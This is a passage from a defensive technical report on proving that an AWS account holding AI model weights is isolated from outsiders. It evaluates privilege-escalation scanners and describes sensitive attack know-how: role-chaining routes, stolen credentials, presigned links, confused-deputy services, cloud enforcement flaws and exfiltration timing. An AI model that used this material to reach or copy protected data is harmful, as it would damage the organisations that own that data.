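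Shevrin and Margalit's implementation leaves out the part of the algorithm that could prove no path exists. When a security team at a large bank used the tool to check 141 targets, 42 searches found no attack of up to ten steps. The researchers caution that this doesn't rule out longer attacks.

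## How often do graph tools miss a real route?

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how often graph tools miss a route from an outside account to a storage bucket. The available tests instead measure how many known techniques for gaining privileges on AWS a tool can detect. The results range from almost none to all, depending largely on who compiled the list.

### A list that doubled in four years

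Datadog launched its catalog, pathfinding.cloud, in December 2025 with 65 techniques. Of these, 27 (42%) could not be detected by any of the open-source tools Datadog evaluated. The announcement doesn't list those tools, but according to haitmg.pl's *5 AWS IAM Privesc Scanners vs 57 Paths* (2026), the catalog's documentation names three: PMapper, Prowler and Salesforce's Cloudsplaining, which looks for risky permissions in policies.

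The catalog covers four kinds of technique, in which a principal changes its own permissions, takes over another principal directly, gives a powerful role to a new resource such as a virtual machine, or takes over an existing resource that already has a role.

The 42% is a share of catalog entries, so it doesn't mean the tools miss 42% of the routes in a real account. Datadog gives variants of a technique their own entries, so a tool that ignores one AWS service may miss several entries. Many techniques also have prerequisites. For example, changing a function's code gains an attacker nothing if the account has no functions or if none of them has a role. The figure is somewhat out of date, because Prowler has since added graph queries that draw on the catalog.

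Seth Art, who created the catalog, ran a similar comparison in 2021 at the security company Bishop Fox. He tested four tools on the company's *IAM Vulnerable*, a deliberately insecure AWS setup that then included 31 techniques. PMapper detected 22 of them, the attack toolkit Pacu 21, Cloudsplaining 19 and the graph tool AWSPX 14. All four missed the same three techniques, about 10% of the list.

The share of techniques that no tool detected rose from 10% to 42% as the list grew from 31 techniques to 65. The two comparisons didn't use the same tools, but Datadog says that open-source tools have fallen behind the research and that some have no maintainer. Some of the added techniques closely resembled ones already on the list. For instance, a technique that uses ordinary CloudFormation stacks was on a 2018 list, but nobody had documented the variant that uses StackSets. Likewise, a high score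 on today's list may be weak evidence that a tool will detect techniques researchers haven't described yet.

### Why tools went wrong in 2021

Bishop Fox also examined how each tool interprets policies. The table shows the main causes of error it found.

| Feature of the account | Likely error | Tools affected |
|---|---|---|
| two policies each grant part of what a technique needs | missed route | AWSPX, Cloudsplaining |
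| the route has more than one step | missed route | Pacu, Cloudsplaining |
| a policy allows everything except a list of actions | missed route | Pacu |
| a second policy denies the action | false alarm | AWSPX, Cloudsplaining |
| a policy covers only certain resources | false alarm | Pacu, Cloudsplaining |
| an SCP blocks the action | false alarm | AWSPX, Pacu, Cloudsplaining |
| a policy has conditions | either | all four |

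These results are five years old, and the tools may have changed. The results show that a tool that covers a technique can still miss it. Bishop Fox's count of 31 was based on each technique in its simplest form, with a single policy and every prerequisite in place. Cloudsplaining could detect a technique in that form but miss it in a real account where the permissions came from two policies.

### Five scanners on 57 paths

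In April 2026, haitmg.pl tested five scanners in a fresh AWS account with 57 escalation paths. As the article discloses, the site's author wrote one of the scanners, cloud-audit, and took 25 of the paths (44%) from its catalog. The other 32 came from IAM Vulnerable.

| Scanner | All 57 paths | 32 from IAM Vulnerable | 25 from cloud-audit | 5 that use role assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cloud-audit | 53 (93%) | 28 | 25 | 4 |
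| Prowler | 37 (65%) | 31 | 6 | 2 |
| Cloudsplaining | 20 (35%) | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| PMapper | 19 (33%) | 14 | 5 | 4 |
| CloudFox | 4 (7%) | 1 | 3 | 4 |

cloud-audit comes first overall, but Prowler leads on the 32 paths from IAM Vulnerable. Without cloud-audit, the other four scanners together miss none of those 32 paths and 15 of the 25 from cloud-audit's catalog. The combined miss rate is therefore 0% or 60%, depending on the list. The 25 paths are documented techniques, so the 15 misses are real gaps, but cloud-audit's perfect score on its own catalog says nothing about what the catalog leaves out.

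The last column covers the five paths from both lists that are most relevant to isolation: a direct role assumption, two chains of roles, a role that trusts everyone and a role that trusts an outside account. Prowler detects only two of these. The article credits Prowler's results to its policy checks and doesn't mention its newer graph queries, which might do better. CloudFox, a reconnaissance tool, scores worst overall but detects four of the five. It only lists which roles trust whom, so a person has to work out the route.

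PMapper finds both chains but misses the role that trusts an outside account, which matters most for WEIGHTS. cloud-audit misses the chain that starts from an administrator because it skips administrators, on the grounds that they have nothing to gain. That reasoning fails for isolation because an administrator of CORPORATE has no rights in WEIGHTS, so the developer needs to know about a route from that administrator to `loader`.

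The scores also contain some noise. haitmg.pl counted detections by searching each scanner's output for the names of resources and techniques. CloudFox lists every role, whether or not it is dangerous, so it initially scored 36 out of 57 before a correction lowered its score to 4.

PMapper's score may have a similar problem. It detected 22 of 31 paths in Bishop Fox's test and 14 of 32 here, though the paths were almost the same. Nine techniques went from detected to missed, and one went from missed to detected. haitmg.pl explains that PMapper looks only for ways to become an administrator, but several of the nine let a principal rewrite its own permissions, which is one of those ways. The setup or the scoring probably accounts for much of the difference.

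### An academic test

Hu, Khurshid and colleagues compared their tool TAC with PMapper, Pacu and Cloudsplaining on 533 tasks. Each task is an AWS configuration with a known route from a starting identity to a target permission. The table gives the share of routes that each tool missed.

| Source of the tasks | Tasks | PMapper | Pacu | Cloudsplaining | TAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| written by a language model, checked by hand | 500 | 12% | 20% | 26% | 0% |
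| IAM Vulnerable | 31 | 29% | 32% | 39% | 0% |
| real configurations from a security startup | 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The percentages correspond to 22, 21 and 19 detections on the 31 public tasks, the same totals that Bishop Fox reported. This match is another reason to doubt the lower PMapper score from 2026. Bishop Fox also recorded PMapper detecting techniques that run code or take over credentials, two kinds of step that Hu and colleagues say it lacks.

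The two real configurations are the most realistic part of the test. They average 204 identities and other entities, compared with 2 in IAM Vulnerable, and each contains a route of at least five steps. But two tasks are too few to give a reliable miss rate, because a tool that misses half of such routes would have a 25% chance of missing both.

TAC's perfect score should also be read with some caution. The language model that wrote the 500 tasks used AWS documentation, published escalation research and examples from IAM Vulnerable. TAC's list of 219 kinds of step also comes from AWS documentation. If the tasks and the list both omit a way of gaining an identity, the score won't reflect that omission.

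The same problem affects the other comparisons, because the tool with the best score usually has a connection to the list:

| Source of the techniques | Number | Connected tool | Its score | Best other score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rhino Security Labs, which makes Pacu | 21 | Pacu | 21 | 19 |
| Bishop Fox's additions, mostly from reading PMapper's code | 10 | PMapper | 7 | 1 |
| cloud-audit's catalog | 25 | cloud-audit | 25 | 6 |
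| Hu and colleagues' synthetic tasks | 500 | TAC | 500 | 440 |

The first two rows split Bishop Fox's 31 techniques from 2021. This pattern can appear without any cheating, because people who study escalation put what they know into both their tools and their tests. For a developer, the scores of the unconnected tools are probably a better guide to how a tool will perform on techniques its makers haven't thought of.

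None of these tests, including haitmg.pl's, gives a false positive rate, so a tool that flagged every principal in every account would get a perfect score in all of them. Hu and colleagues assume that all four tools have perfect precision, because each reports a route only when the configuration meets every precondition. Bishop Fox's results contradict this, at least for the 2021 versions of Pacu and Cloudsplaining, which ignored limits on resources.

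### Administrator rights and stored data

Most of the techniques in these tests end with a principal gaining administrator rights in one account. Neither of the two lists, of 31 and 57, contains a path whose goal is to read a bucket in another account. Hu and colleagues' tasks come closer, because the target can be any permission. In their example from the Capital One breach, the target is permission to read stored files. Hu and colleagues don't give separate results for such targets or for routes between accounts.

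An outsider who becomes an administrator of WEIGHTS can read the weights, so a tool that finds routes to administrator rights finds some of the routes that matter. But `loader` isn't an administrator, so a tool that searches only for those routes may not report that `build` can assume `loader`, even if it models role assumption correctly.

*CloudLens* (2024) says that PMapper can't detect attacks on data because its graph contains no data stores. The paper's own tool, CloudExploit, found 507 users who could carry out at least one of six kinds of attack, including data theft and ransomware, while PMapper flagged far fewer. The difference doesn't measure PMapper's miss rate, because PMapper was looking for only one of the six kinds. PMapper can also answer a query about a particular S3 action, as tecRacer's upload example showed, but the user has to know which action to ask about.

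Even a tool with good queries may miss routes between accounts. Prowler limits the results of a custom query to the provider and scan the user selected, and its scan table identifies each provider by an AWS account. A query on the scan of WEIGHTS might therefore show that `loader` trusts `build`, but it probably couldn't continue into CORPORATE to find `engineer`. According to Prowler's documentation, a query can also return nothing because the scan lacked permission to collect the necessary data.

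### How one missing edge becomes a clean result

A missing kind of edge doesn't always make a tool report isolation wrongly. Take a real route

p₀ → p₁ → … → pₖ → weights

and let pⱼ be the last principal on it that is outside WEIGHTS. A backward search from the bucket reaches pⱼ only if the tool has drawn every edge from pⱼ to the weights. If the missing edge comes earlier in the route, the search still finds pⱼ and reports a problem, although its list of outsiders is too short. If the missing edge comes at pⱼ or later, the search finds no outsider on this route at all.

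In the normal example, the last outsider is `build`. A tool that can't detect how `engineer` runs code as `build` still reports `build`, so the developer knows that WEIGHTS isn't isolated.

Now suppose the developer fixes this by removing `build` from `loader`'s trust policy and moving the build job into WEIGHTS, where AWS CodeBuild runs it as `loader`. `engineer` can still edit the script, so the real route is

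engineer → loader → model-weights

AWSHound doesn't yet model CodeBuild, according to SpecterOps. Its search starts with `loader`, finds no edge from an outsider and stops. AWSHound evaluates every policy correctly but reports no route, even though `engineer` is now one step closer to the weights. A second scanner may not help, because the CodeBuild techniques in haitmg.pl's benchmark involve creating or changing a build project, which requires AWS permissions, while `engineer` only has to edit a file.

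A tool is more likely to miss a longer route because it has to cover every step. If it covers each step with probability c, and the steps are independent, it finds a complete route of k steps with probability cᵏ. With c = 0.9, that is 73% for three steps and 59% for five. Real steps aren't independent, because a tool that lacks one CodeBuild edge lacks them all, but the calculation helps explain how a tool can do well on single techniques and badly on long routes.

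A developer who runs several tools and combines their reports can still miss a route. One tool may detect only the first step and another only the second, so neither reports the route. To find it, the developer would have to merge the tools' edges into one graph and search that.

After repairs, a clean report may also mean only that the remaining routes are ones the tool misses. Suppose an account has ten separate routes to the weights and the tool misses 40% of them. It reports six and the developer closes them. The next report is clean, but four routes are still open, and the tool's miss rate on those is 100%.

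A developer can find some of the missing edges by listing every service named in the trust policies in WEIGHTS and comparing that list with the services the tool models. This works because an AWS service can run under a role only if the role's trust policy names that service, as Bishop Fox explains. In the repaired example, `loader`'s trust policy would have to name CodeBuild, which AWSHound doesn't cover, so the developer should treat the role as open until someone has checked who controls the build. The comparison can find only steps that go through an AWS service.

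### Testing a tool on routes that are known to work

Datadog Security Labs' *Pathfinding Labs* (2026) offers more than 100 insecure AWS environments that anyone can set up in a test account. Datadog began building them to check the entries in its catalog. Each has a script that carries out the attack, so a tool that doesn't report the route has missed a real one.

The labs include multi-step chains and routes between accounts, which the older tests mostly lack. One closely resembles the question about model weights. A starting user can assume a first role, which can assume a second, which can assume a third, and only the third role has permission to read a bucket. The correct list of principals that can reach the bucket contains the user and all three roles.

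Datadog suggests using the labs to measure how completely graph tools reconstruct the routes, but its announcement gives no scores. SpecterOps's launch post for AWSHound, published three months later, gives no results on the labs either.

A developer can run the test with its own tool, in accounts that have no connection to the real weights. The most useful labs are the chain that ends at a bucket and those that cross between accounts. The labs contain only techniques that someone has already documented, so they aren't a random sample of the routes in real accounts. If they were, and the tool found all the routes in 100 labs, the developer could be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 3% of real routes. A failure is easier to interpret, because if the tool lists only the third role as a reader of the bucket, the developer knows not to use it as evidence about indirect access.

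## Which ways of reading the weights do policies not show?

Suppose the developer fixes the example so that `build` can no longer assume `loader` and nobody outside WEIGHTS can edit the build scripts. Every policy is now correct and every tool reports isolation, but an outsider may still get the weights.

Stolen credentials, presigned links, services that act for the wrong customer, and flaws in the cloud's own checks make the isolation property false without changing anything a policy tool reads. In each case, an outsider either uses a permitted identity or gets the cloud to answer a read request on their behalf. Other leaks leave the property true. For example, if a program in WEIGHTS copies the weights somewhere else, an outsider can read the copy without requesting a file from the account.

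### Stolen credentials

AWS recognizes `loader` by its credentials. Anyone who copies them can send requests as `loader` while they remain valid. In the formula, this is an arrow from the thief to `loader`. A policy tool can't find this arrow, because policies don't record who has a copy of the credentials.

The European Commission lost data this way in March 2026. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU's institutions, concluded with high confidence that the attackers got an AWS key through a compromised version of the security scanner Trivy. The Commission had received that version through ordinary software updates. The attackers had the key on March 19 and used it to create a new access key for an existing user, apparently to avoid detection. The first alerts came on March 24. The attackers took about 340 GB of data, which is the size of a model with 170 billion parameters stored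 at two bytes each.

The stolen key also had management rights over other Commission accounts, although CERT-EU found no sign that the attackers had moved into them. A key with similar rights could also give attackers access to a separate account that holds model weights.

CERT-EU recommends giving build pipelines only the permissions they need, replacing keys regularly, and watching for unusual API calls. Temporary credentials, such as those of `loader`, limit how long a stolen copy works, but an attacker who still controls the machine can keep collecting new credentials.

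### Presigned links

A presigned URL is a link to one file, signed with somebody's credentials. S3 treats a request made with the link as coming from the signer, so anyone with the link can read the file without an AWS account. AWS's *Download and upload objects with presigned URLs* calls them "bearer tokens". Azure's shared access signatures work in much the same way. `loader` can create a presigned URL for any file it may read. Doing so changes no policy, so IAM Access Analyzer reports nothing new.

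A link signed with a user's long-term key can last up to seven days. A link signed with a role's temporary credentials stops working when those credentials expire. By default, that is after an hour for an assumed role, and it is typically after about six hours for a role on a virtual machine. People can use a link any number of times before it expires. S3 checks the expiry time only when a request arrives, so a large weights file can finish downloading long after the link has expired.

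AWS suggests two restrictions. A bucket policy can deny requests whose signature is more than, say, ten minutes old. It can also deny every request from outside a particular network. The network rule is more useful for model weights because it applies to ordinary requests as well as to links, so it also blocks stolen credentials that someone uses from elsewhere. A solver can prove that the policy has this effect:

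∀ q, ∀ o ∈ O, ∀ c : read(q, o, c) ⇒ (c is a request from the private network of WEIGHTS)

The thief would then have to run something inside that network. Theft would still be possible, but the developer would need to find out who can run code on a limited set of machines, instead of who has copied a secret, which nobody can determine from the policies. The developer should check the rule for exceptions. AWS's example, written for an identity-based policy, exempts requests that an AWS service makes on the principal's behalf.

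### Services that act for the wrong customer

Many cloud services read or write files for thousands of customers. When a bucket policy admits such a service, it authorizes the service, not the customer who configured it. AWS's *The confused deputy problem* gives the example of a bucket that admits the logging service CloudTrail without conditions. A stranger who knows the bucket's name can then have CloudTrail deliver logs to it from the stranger's own account. The same mistake with a service that reads files could deliver weights to a stranger, and IAM Access Analyzer would not report it because it omits service principals. Security researchers call a service misused this way a confused deputy, because it uses its own permissions to act for someone who lacks them.

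AWS services can attach to a request the account and organization they are acting for. The developer can therefore admit a service to `model-weights` only when `aws:SourceAccount` is WEIGHTS. The similar condition `aws:SourceOrgID` is too broad for isolation, since it lets the service act for TRAINING or CORPORATE, just as the faulty variant admits them directly. If B is the formula for the bucket policy, a solver can look for a mistake by searching for a solution to

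B ∧ (p is an AWS service) ∧ ¬(source account = "WEIGHTS")

AWS also provides an RCP that applies this kind of protection to every bucket in an organization. It uses the organization's ID and skips requests without a source account, to avoid breaking services that never supply one. The bucket policy's condition is stricter in both respects.

Outside companies can become confused deputies as well. Suppose a company monitors AWS accounts for many customers and has a role in each. One customer could give the company the name of another customer's role and so reach that customer's data. To prevent this, the company assigns each customer an external ID and includes it whenever it assumes that customer's role. The customer's trust policy requires the right ID. IAM Access Analyzer reports that the company's account has access, but whether the access is safe depends on how the company handles the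 IDs. A developer can avoid the problem by giving no outside company a role that can read the weights.

These conditions work only if the service correctly tracks whom it is acting for. Datadog Security Labs' *A confused deputy vulnerability in AWS AppSync* (2022) describes how AppSync, a service for building APIs, failed to do this. AppSync acts through roles that its customers create. It was supposed to reject a role from another customer's account, but its check missed requests that capitalized one field's name differently. The researchers could therefore make AppSync use any role that trusted it, in any account, if they knew the role's name.

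The victim's trust policy was the ordinary one for AppSync, and the victim's logs would have shown only normal AppSync activity. AWS (2022) fixed the flaw and said it found no misuse outside the researcher's own accounts in logs going back to the service's launch. A source-account condition in the trust policy might have stopped the attack, but Datadog doesn't report testing one.

### Flaws in the cloud's own enforcement

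The AppSync flaw affected only roles that trusted one service. Two later flaws at Microsoft reached much further.

Wiz's *CosmosEscape* describes an attack on Cosmos DB, Azure's main database service. Researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, used queries to their own database to break out of the restricted environment where Azure ran them. This gave them control of a gateway that handled queries for many customers. From there they reached a signing key that could retrieve any Cosmos DB account's primary key, which gives full access to the account's data. The signing key also gave access to a directory of accounts, so an attacker could have looked up a particular organization's databases.

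An outsider could have read everything in a customer's database even if the access rules were flawless and the database was closed to the public internet. The gateway enforced the network restrictions, so whoever controlled it could ignore them. People don't normally keep weights files in Cosmos DB, but a storage service with the same design would have the same weakness.

Mollema's *One Token to rule them all* (2025) describes a flaw in Microsoft's Entra ID. Microsoft's own services used undocumented tokens to act for users, and one old interface didn't properly check which tenant a token came from. Mollema used a token from a test tenant to act as the most powerful kind of administrator in another tenant. Such administrators can grant themselves rights on Azure subscriptions, so an attacker could have read the weights in `labweights`. No setting in the victim's tenant would have prevented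 this. Reading the directory left no logs, and changes to it would usually have left entries that seemed to come from a real administrator.

| Flaw | Reported | First fix | Provider's finding on misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppSync | September 1, 2022 | September 6, 2022 | none outside the researcher's accounts |
| Entra ID | July 14, 2025 | July 17, 2025 | none detected |
| Cosmos DB | November 20, 2025 | November 22, 2025 | none beyond the researchers' tests |

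Both providers acted quickly, although Microsoft didn't finish permanently repairing Cosmos DB until July 2026. None of the disclosures gives the date the flaw first appeared, so outsiders can't tell how long customers were exposed. The evidence against misuse is strongest for AppSync, because AWS checked the logs back to the service's launch. For Entra ID, customers can't check whether anyone read their directory.

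How often this happens is hard to judge because the public record includes only flaws that someone found and disclosed. Claims Journal's *Cyber Firm Wiz Says Flaw Could Have Led to Mass Exposure* (2026) quotes Karl Fosaaen of the security firm NetSpi as saying that such discoveries happen periodically across cloud services. Wiz found a similar flaw in Cosmos DB in 2021.

A proof about policies assumes that the cloud enforces them. A flaw like these makes that assumption false, although the proof is still valid as mathematics. The developer can limit the damage by encrypting the weights before uploading them, so that a flaw in the storage service would expose only unreadable files. The machines that run the model still need the decryption key, so encryption gives less protection against a flaw like the one in Entra ID, which could let an attacker take over the account and look for the key.

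### The provider's own access

A cloud provider's systems generally have to be able to handle its customers' data, and some of its staff administer those systems. Microsoft's gateway, for example, could reach every customer's database before Wiz found a way in, because it needed that access to function. The provider's systems and staff are both outside D. If the definition of isolation counted them as principals, hardly any account in a public cloud would satisfy it. Anyone who claims isolation therefore has to state the assumption that the provider doesn't misuse its access.

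How reasonable that assumption is depends on the provider. Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt (2026), in *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security*, tested 32 clusters from 25 providers, mostly "neoclouds" (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips). One provider confirmed that its key could log in to every machine in the cluster without a password. Whoever held that key had full control of each machine, and no customer policy mentioned it. The article also criticizes providers whose employees can get privileged access to customers' logs without permission. It doesn't say how many providers this applies to, and it reports no comparable finding about staff at AWS, Google Cloud or Azure.

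According to Nanos and colleagues, frontier AI developers usually rent whole physical machines and restrict the operator to read-only access. Some processors and accelerators can encrypt their memory so that the provider's software can't read it, a technique called confidential computing. The developer then has to trust the chip maker instead. Where the hardware doesn't provide protection, the evidence is contracts, audits and the provider's records of its own access, which policy tools don't read.

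### Copies outside the bucket

A machine that trains or runs a model usually copies the weights from the bucket to a file system or local disk, then to ordinary memory, then to the accelerators. The formula covers only objects stored in WEIGHTS. If TRAINING has a copy on its own file system, anyone with access to that file system can read the weights, even though the property still holds for WEIGHTS.

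An external analyzer covers disk snapshots and shared file systems. Local disks and memory have no policies to check, so their safety depends on how well the provider isolates customers from one another and erases the data they leave behind. Cloudflare (2026) disclosed a flaw in its container service that could expose data left on disks by earlier workloads. *Cloudflare Fixes Flaw That Let One Container Read Another Customer's Leftover Disk* (The Hacker News, 2026) explains that customers could read data left by other accounts' deleted containers on the same servers.

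Data can also leak from memory. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reports a flaw that let a virtual machine read its host's memory in a live service run by the web platform Vercel. The flaw exposed ordinary memory, which weights normally pass through on their way to an accelerator.

Nanos and colleagues also found weak separation between customers in other places that can hold copies of weights. At one provider, they could see 532 names and endpoints on the fast network that connects the machines, some of them belonging to other customers. They stopped there, so they didn't show that they could read data in transit. At several other providers, their test program escaped from its container and took control of the surrounding virtual machine. They didn't try to escape the virtual machine, which was a second barrier between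 customers. Renting the whole physical machine removes the risk from customers sharing it, but not from whoever rented it before. Some network cards are small computers with their own operating system, and reinstalling the server doesn't clean them.

Software can also create copies that the developer doesn't know about. *Pickle in the Middle*, by Palo Alto Networks' research team Unit 42, describes a flaw in Google's software for uploading models to Vertex AI, its machine learning platform. If the user didn't choose a bucket for the upload, the software used one with a predictable name and didn't check who owned it. An outsider who had already created a bucket with that name would have received the model. Policy Analyzer would have reported nothing wrong with the developer's own bucket, because the developer's software sent the weights out. Google finished fixing the flaw on April 15, 2026,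 and Unit 42 recommends always specifying the bucket.

The same research showed that Vertex AI loads copies of deployed models into a project that belongs to Google. The researchers gained access to a service account there and used it to read other deployed models, including a complete one with trained weights. The models were all in Unit 42's test environment, so this doesn't demonstrate theft from another customer. But a developer that checks only its own project misses the project where the model runs.

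The developer needs a list of every place that holds the weights, including temporary ones, and a check suited to each. If the developer encrypts local disks and destroys the key after the job, the data left on them becomes unreadable.

### Software that sends the weights out

Suppose WEIGHTS runs a Kubernetes cluster in which one container loads the model as `loader` and another forwards logs to CORPORATE. The first container crashes, and the system saves its memory to a directory that the second container reads. The second container then forwards part of the weights to CORPORATE. The isolation property is true throughout, because only `loader` read the bucket. It would also be true if a permitted reader deliberately copied the weights to a laptop.

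The case is different if an outsider controls the software. Unit 42's *ModeLeak* describes how someone could publish a poisoned model that a company then unknowingly deploys on Vertex AI. The model could then send out the company's other models and the small files that contain its fine-tuning. The outsider has gained the use of an identity inside the account, so the property is false even though no policy has changed.

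Both cases need a way for data to leave, so the developer can block them by limiting outgoing connections. The draft SL5 standard allows no outgoing connections, while a more ordinary setup allows them only to listed destinations. If S3 is on the list, the developer also has to restrict which buckets the machines can write to, because an outsider can have a bucket on S3 too. Kubernetes has its own rules on who can start containers and which containers can communicate, and these need a separate review.

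A limit on the speed of outgoing traffic helps where some has to be allowed. The amount that can leak is at most

leak = speed × time until someone stops it

Copying out a terabyte of weights takes a little over two hours at 1 gigabit per second and about nine days at 10 megabits per second. In the Commission's case, five days passed between the theft of the key and the first alerts, enough time for an attacker to copy 540 GB at the slower speed. With the same delay, the limit would have to be well below 10 megabits per second to prevent an attacker from copying most of a one-terabyte model.

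## How can the result be kept true as policies change?

A developer can get a clean result from every check described so far and lose isolation a minute later because someone edits a bucket policy. Each tool analyzes the policies that were in force when it read them. IAM Access Analyzer repeats its analysis automatically, but it can take from minutes to a day to pick up a change.

### How long a change can go unanalyzed

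According to AWS, an external analyzer normally analyzes a new or edited policy within about 30 minutes, but some changes take longer. The analyzer checks the account-wide Block Public Access setting only once every six hours. It also checks multi-Region access points, which give one address to copies of a bucket in several regions, every six hours. An edit to an RCP doesn't trigger a scan, so the analyzer picks it up in its next periodic scan, within 24 hours. An ordinary edit can take just as long if CloudTrail has a problem delivering its logs.

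| Change | Longest delay | Data an outsider could copy at 1 gigabit per second |
|---|---|---|
| most policy edits | about 30 minutes | 225 GB |
| account-level Block Public Access, multi-Region access points | 6 hours | 2.7 TB |
| RCPs, and edits affected by a log delivery problem | 24 hours | 10.8 TB |

Because of the six-hour delay, a bucket can be public for hours before a finding appears if an administrator turns off the account-level block. AWS warns that a finding about a public bucket can also stay active for hours after an administrator turns the block on and the public loses access.

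A developer can request a scan of a resource at any time, through the analyzer's web page or the `StartResourceScan` operation. A deployment script could end with that call, which would shorten the delay for changes made by the script but not for manual edits.

### A grant between two scans

Suppose an administrator adds the faulty statement to the policy on `model-weights` and removes it 20 minutes later. Meanwhile, a job in TRAINING that already has a broad storage policy copies one terabyte at 10 gigabits per second, which takes a little over 13 minutes.

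| Time | Event | Active finding on the bucket |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | the administrator adds the statement | none |
| 10:04 | the job in TRAINING starts copying | none |
| 10:18 | the job has finished | none |
| 10:20 | the administrator removes the statement | none |
| 10:25 | the analyzer scans the bucket | none, because the policy is back to normal |

AWS doesn't say the analyzer checks earlier versions of a policy, so this grant could go unreported. If the scan had happened at 10:10, the analyzer would have created a finding, then marked it "Resolved" after the statement was gone. A weekly report that counts only active findings would look the same in both cases, so the developer should review resolved findings too.

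A developer can also check the access logs. CloudTrail records edits to bucket policies by default, but it records reads of individual files only if someone has already turned that on. Logging reads costs extra and is worth paying for on a bucket of weights. With both kinds of entry, the developer could find the edit at 10:00 and the reads from TRAINING that followed it.

The log entry for a policy edit includes the new policy's text, so a developer can collect every version that was ever in force and run a solver-based check on each. This covers the time between scans, but only after the fact. Indirect access is harder to trace because the logs show the reads as coming from `loader`, so the developer has to find the earlier entry that records who assumed the role. Checking logs can't recover a stolen copy, so it's better to stop a faulty policy from taking effect.

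### Checks before a change takes effect

IAM Access Analyzer offers three custom policy checks that companies can run on a policy before deploying it. AWS (2024) suggests adding them to the pipeline that reviews and deploys policies, so that any policy that fails goes back to its author. AWS also provides the checks in an extension for the code editor VS Code, where they work on plain policy documents, CloudFormation templates and plans from Terraform, a tool for setting up cloud resources.

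Two of the checks, CheckNoNewAccess and CheckAccessNotGranted, use the policy comparison and the search for critical permissions described earlier. The third, CheckNoPublicAccess, checks whether a resource-based policy could make a given type of resource public. According to AWS, it supports buckets, access points, encryption keys and role trust policies, among others.

In the example, an administrator proposes a bucket policy with this extra statement:

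```
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Principal": "*",
  "Action": "s3:GetObject",
  "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::model-weights/*",
  "Condition": {
    "StringEquals": { "aws:PrincipalOrgID": "o-lab" }
  }
}
```

The pipeline then compares the proposed policy with the approved one:

```
aws accessanalyzer check-no-new-access \
    --existing-policy-document file://approved.json \
    --new-policy-document file://proposed.json \
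    --policy-type RESOURCE_POLICY
```

The new statement would let a role in TRAINING read the weights, so the check returns `FAIL` and identifies that statement, and the pipeline stops. The other two checks are less suitable for this bucket.

| Check | Normal bucket policy | Proposed bucket policy |
|---|---|---|
| CheckNoNewAccess, compared with the approved policy | pass | fail |
| CheckAccessNotGranted, for reading files | fail, because `loader` may read | fail |
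| CheckNoPublicAccess | pass | pass |

The last result assumes that CheckNoPublicAccess defines "public" the way Block Public Access does, so that a grant to one organization doesn't count as public. CheckAccessNotGranted can't distinguish `loader` from an outsider, but it is useful for checking identity-based policies in TRAINING and CORPORATE. None of those policies should allow reading `model-weights` or assuming a role in WEIGHTS.

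A policy also fails CheckNoNewAccess when somebody removes a restriction from it without adding a reader. In an example from AWS, the new policy fails because it allows the same actions as the old one but lacks its condition. The policy on `model-weights` would likewise fail if an administrator deleted a network condition from it.

The developer can use an approved reference policy as the "existing" policy, instead of the one now in force. AWS's *CheckNoNewAccess* points to a collection of reference policies written for this purpose. Comparing every proposal with the same approved policy solves the problem of an old version that already has the fault. Anyone who can edit the reference policy can change what passes, so it needs the same protection as the bucket policy.

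A CheckNoNewAccess request contains only two policy documents and a policy type, so the check can't account for other policies, access control lists, or who can act as `loader`. It also can't detect access that grows without a policy edit, for example when a fourth account joins the organization while the faulty statement is in force.

An administrator can also bypass a pipeline check by editing the bucket policy on the AWS website. In the example, the pipeline might be the build service in CORPORATE, where `engineer` can edit the scripts and so could delete the line that runs the check.

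### A limit above the bucket policy

An RCP applies no matter how someone edits the bucket policy. This one covers every S3 resource in the account it is attached to:

```
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Effect": "Deny",
    "Principal": "*",
    "Action": "s3:*",
    "Resource": "*",
    "Condition": {
      "StringNotEquals": { "aws:PrincipalAccount": "111122223333" }
    }
  }]
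}
```

The number stands for WEIGHTS, and AWS refuses any request from another account. The policy denies all S3 actions because an outsider who could edit the bucket policy or an access control list would be a danger even without being able to read files. Denying all of them should also stop outsiders from requesting credentials through S3 Access Grants. A rule that denied only reads might not, since those credentials belong to a role in the account that holds the data.

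With this RCP in place, the faulty statement has no effect on TRAINING or CORPORATE. If read_B means reading under the bucket policy B, the developer now has

∀ B, ∀ p ∉ D, ∀ o ∈ O, ∀ c : ¬ read_B(p, o, c)

The formula covers every bucket policy, including ones that nobody has written yet. It holds because the RCP denies every p outside the account.

The RCP makes the proof much smaller. Without it, the developer has to analyze the bucket policy, access control list and access points of every bucket that holds weights, and repeat the analysis after every edit. With it, direct access depends on one short policy, its attachment to WEIGHTS, and who can change either. A solver can check the policy's text once, and the result stays valid until someone edits that text.

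The RCP needs a second statement for indirect access, to stop outsiders from assuming roles in WEIGHTS. This statement has to exempt AWS services, because a virtual machine gets its role's credentials through one. The trust policies then need source-account conditions to protect against confused deputies. Outside identity providers also need attention, because a GitHub job, for example, can use a token to obtain a role's credentials without an AWS account. Since February 2026, RCPs have been able to test details of such tokens from Google, GitHub, CircleCI and Oracle's cloud (AWS, 2026). If the weights account doesn't need these providers, the developer can deny that kind of role assumption.

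RCPs don't restrict service-linked roles, which AWS services use for their own work. They also don't protect resources in the organization's management account, so WEIGHTS has to be an ordinary member account. Only some AWS services support RCPs, so the developer has to check whether they cover each place that holds a copy of the weights, such as disk snapshots. An RCP of this kind doesn't stop a request made with credentials stolen from `loader` or a presigned link it created, because AWS treats both as requests from WEIGHTS.

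Administrators in WEIGHTS can't edit or detach the RCP, but they may be able to take the account out of the organization, which would stop the RCP from applying, unless an SCP forbids that. Administrators of the management account can detach the RCP, and so can anyone to whom they have delegated policy management. If the RCP is attached to a group of accounts instead of to WEIGHTS itself, moving WEIGHTS out of the group has the same effect as detaching it. The developer should count everyone who can make any of these changes among those who could break isolation, and keep the list short.

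Removing the RCP is now the most important change to detect, but RCP changes are the ones that IAM Access Analyzer can take 24 hours to pick up. An alert on the CloudTrail entry for detaching or editing the policy would be much faster.

### Testing the real account

Live tests are slower than a solver and cover far fewer requests, but they use AWS's real authorization engine. They can reveal a mistake in Zelkova's translation of a policy, a setting the analyzer doesn't read, or an RCP that nobody attached.

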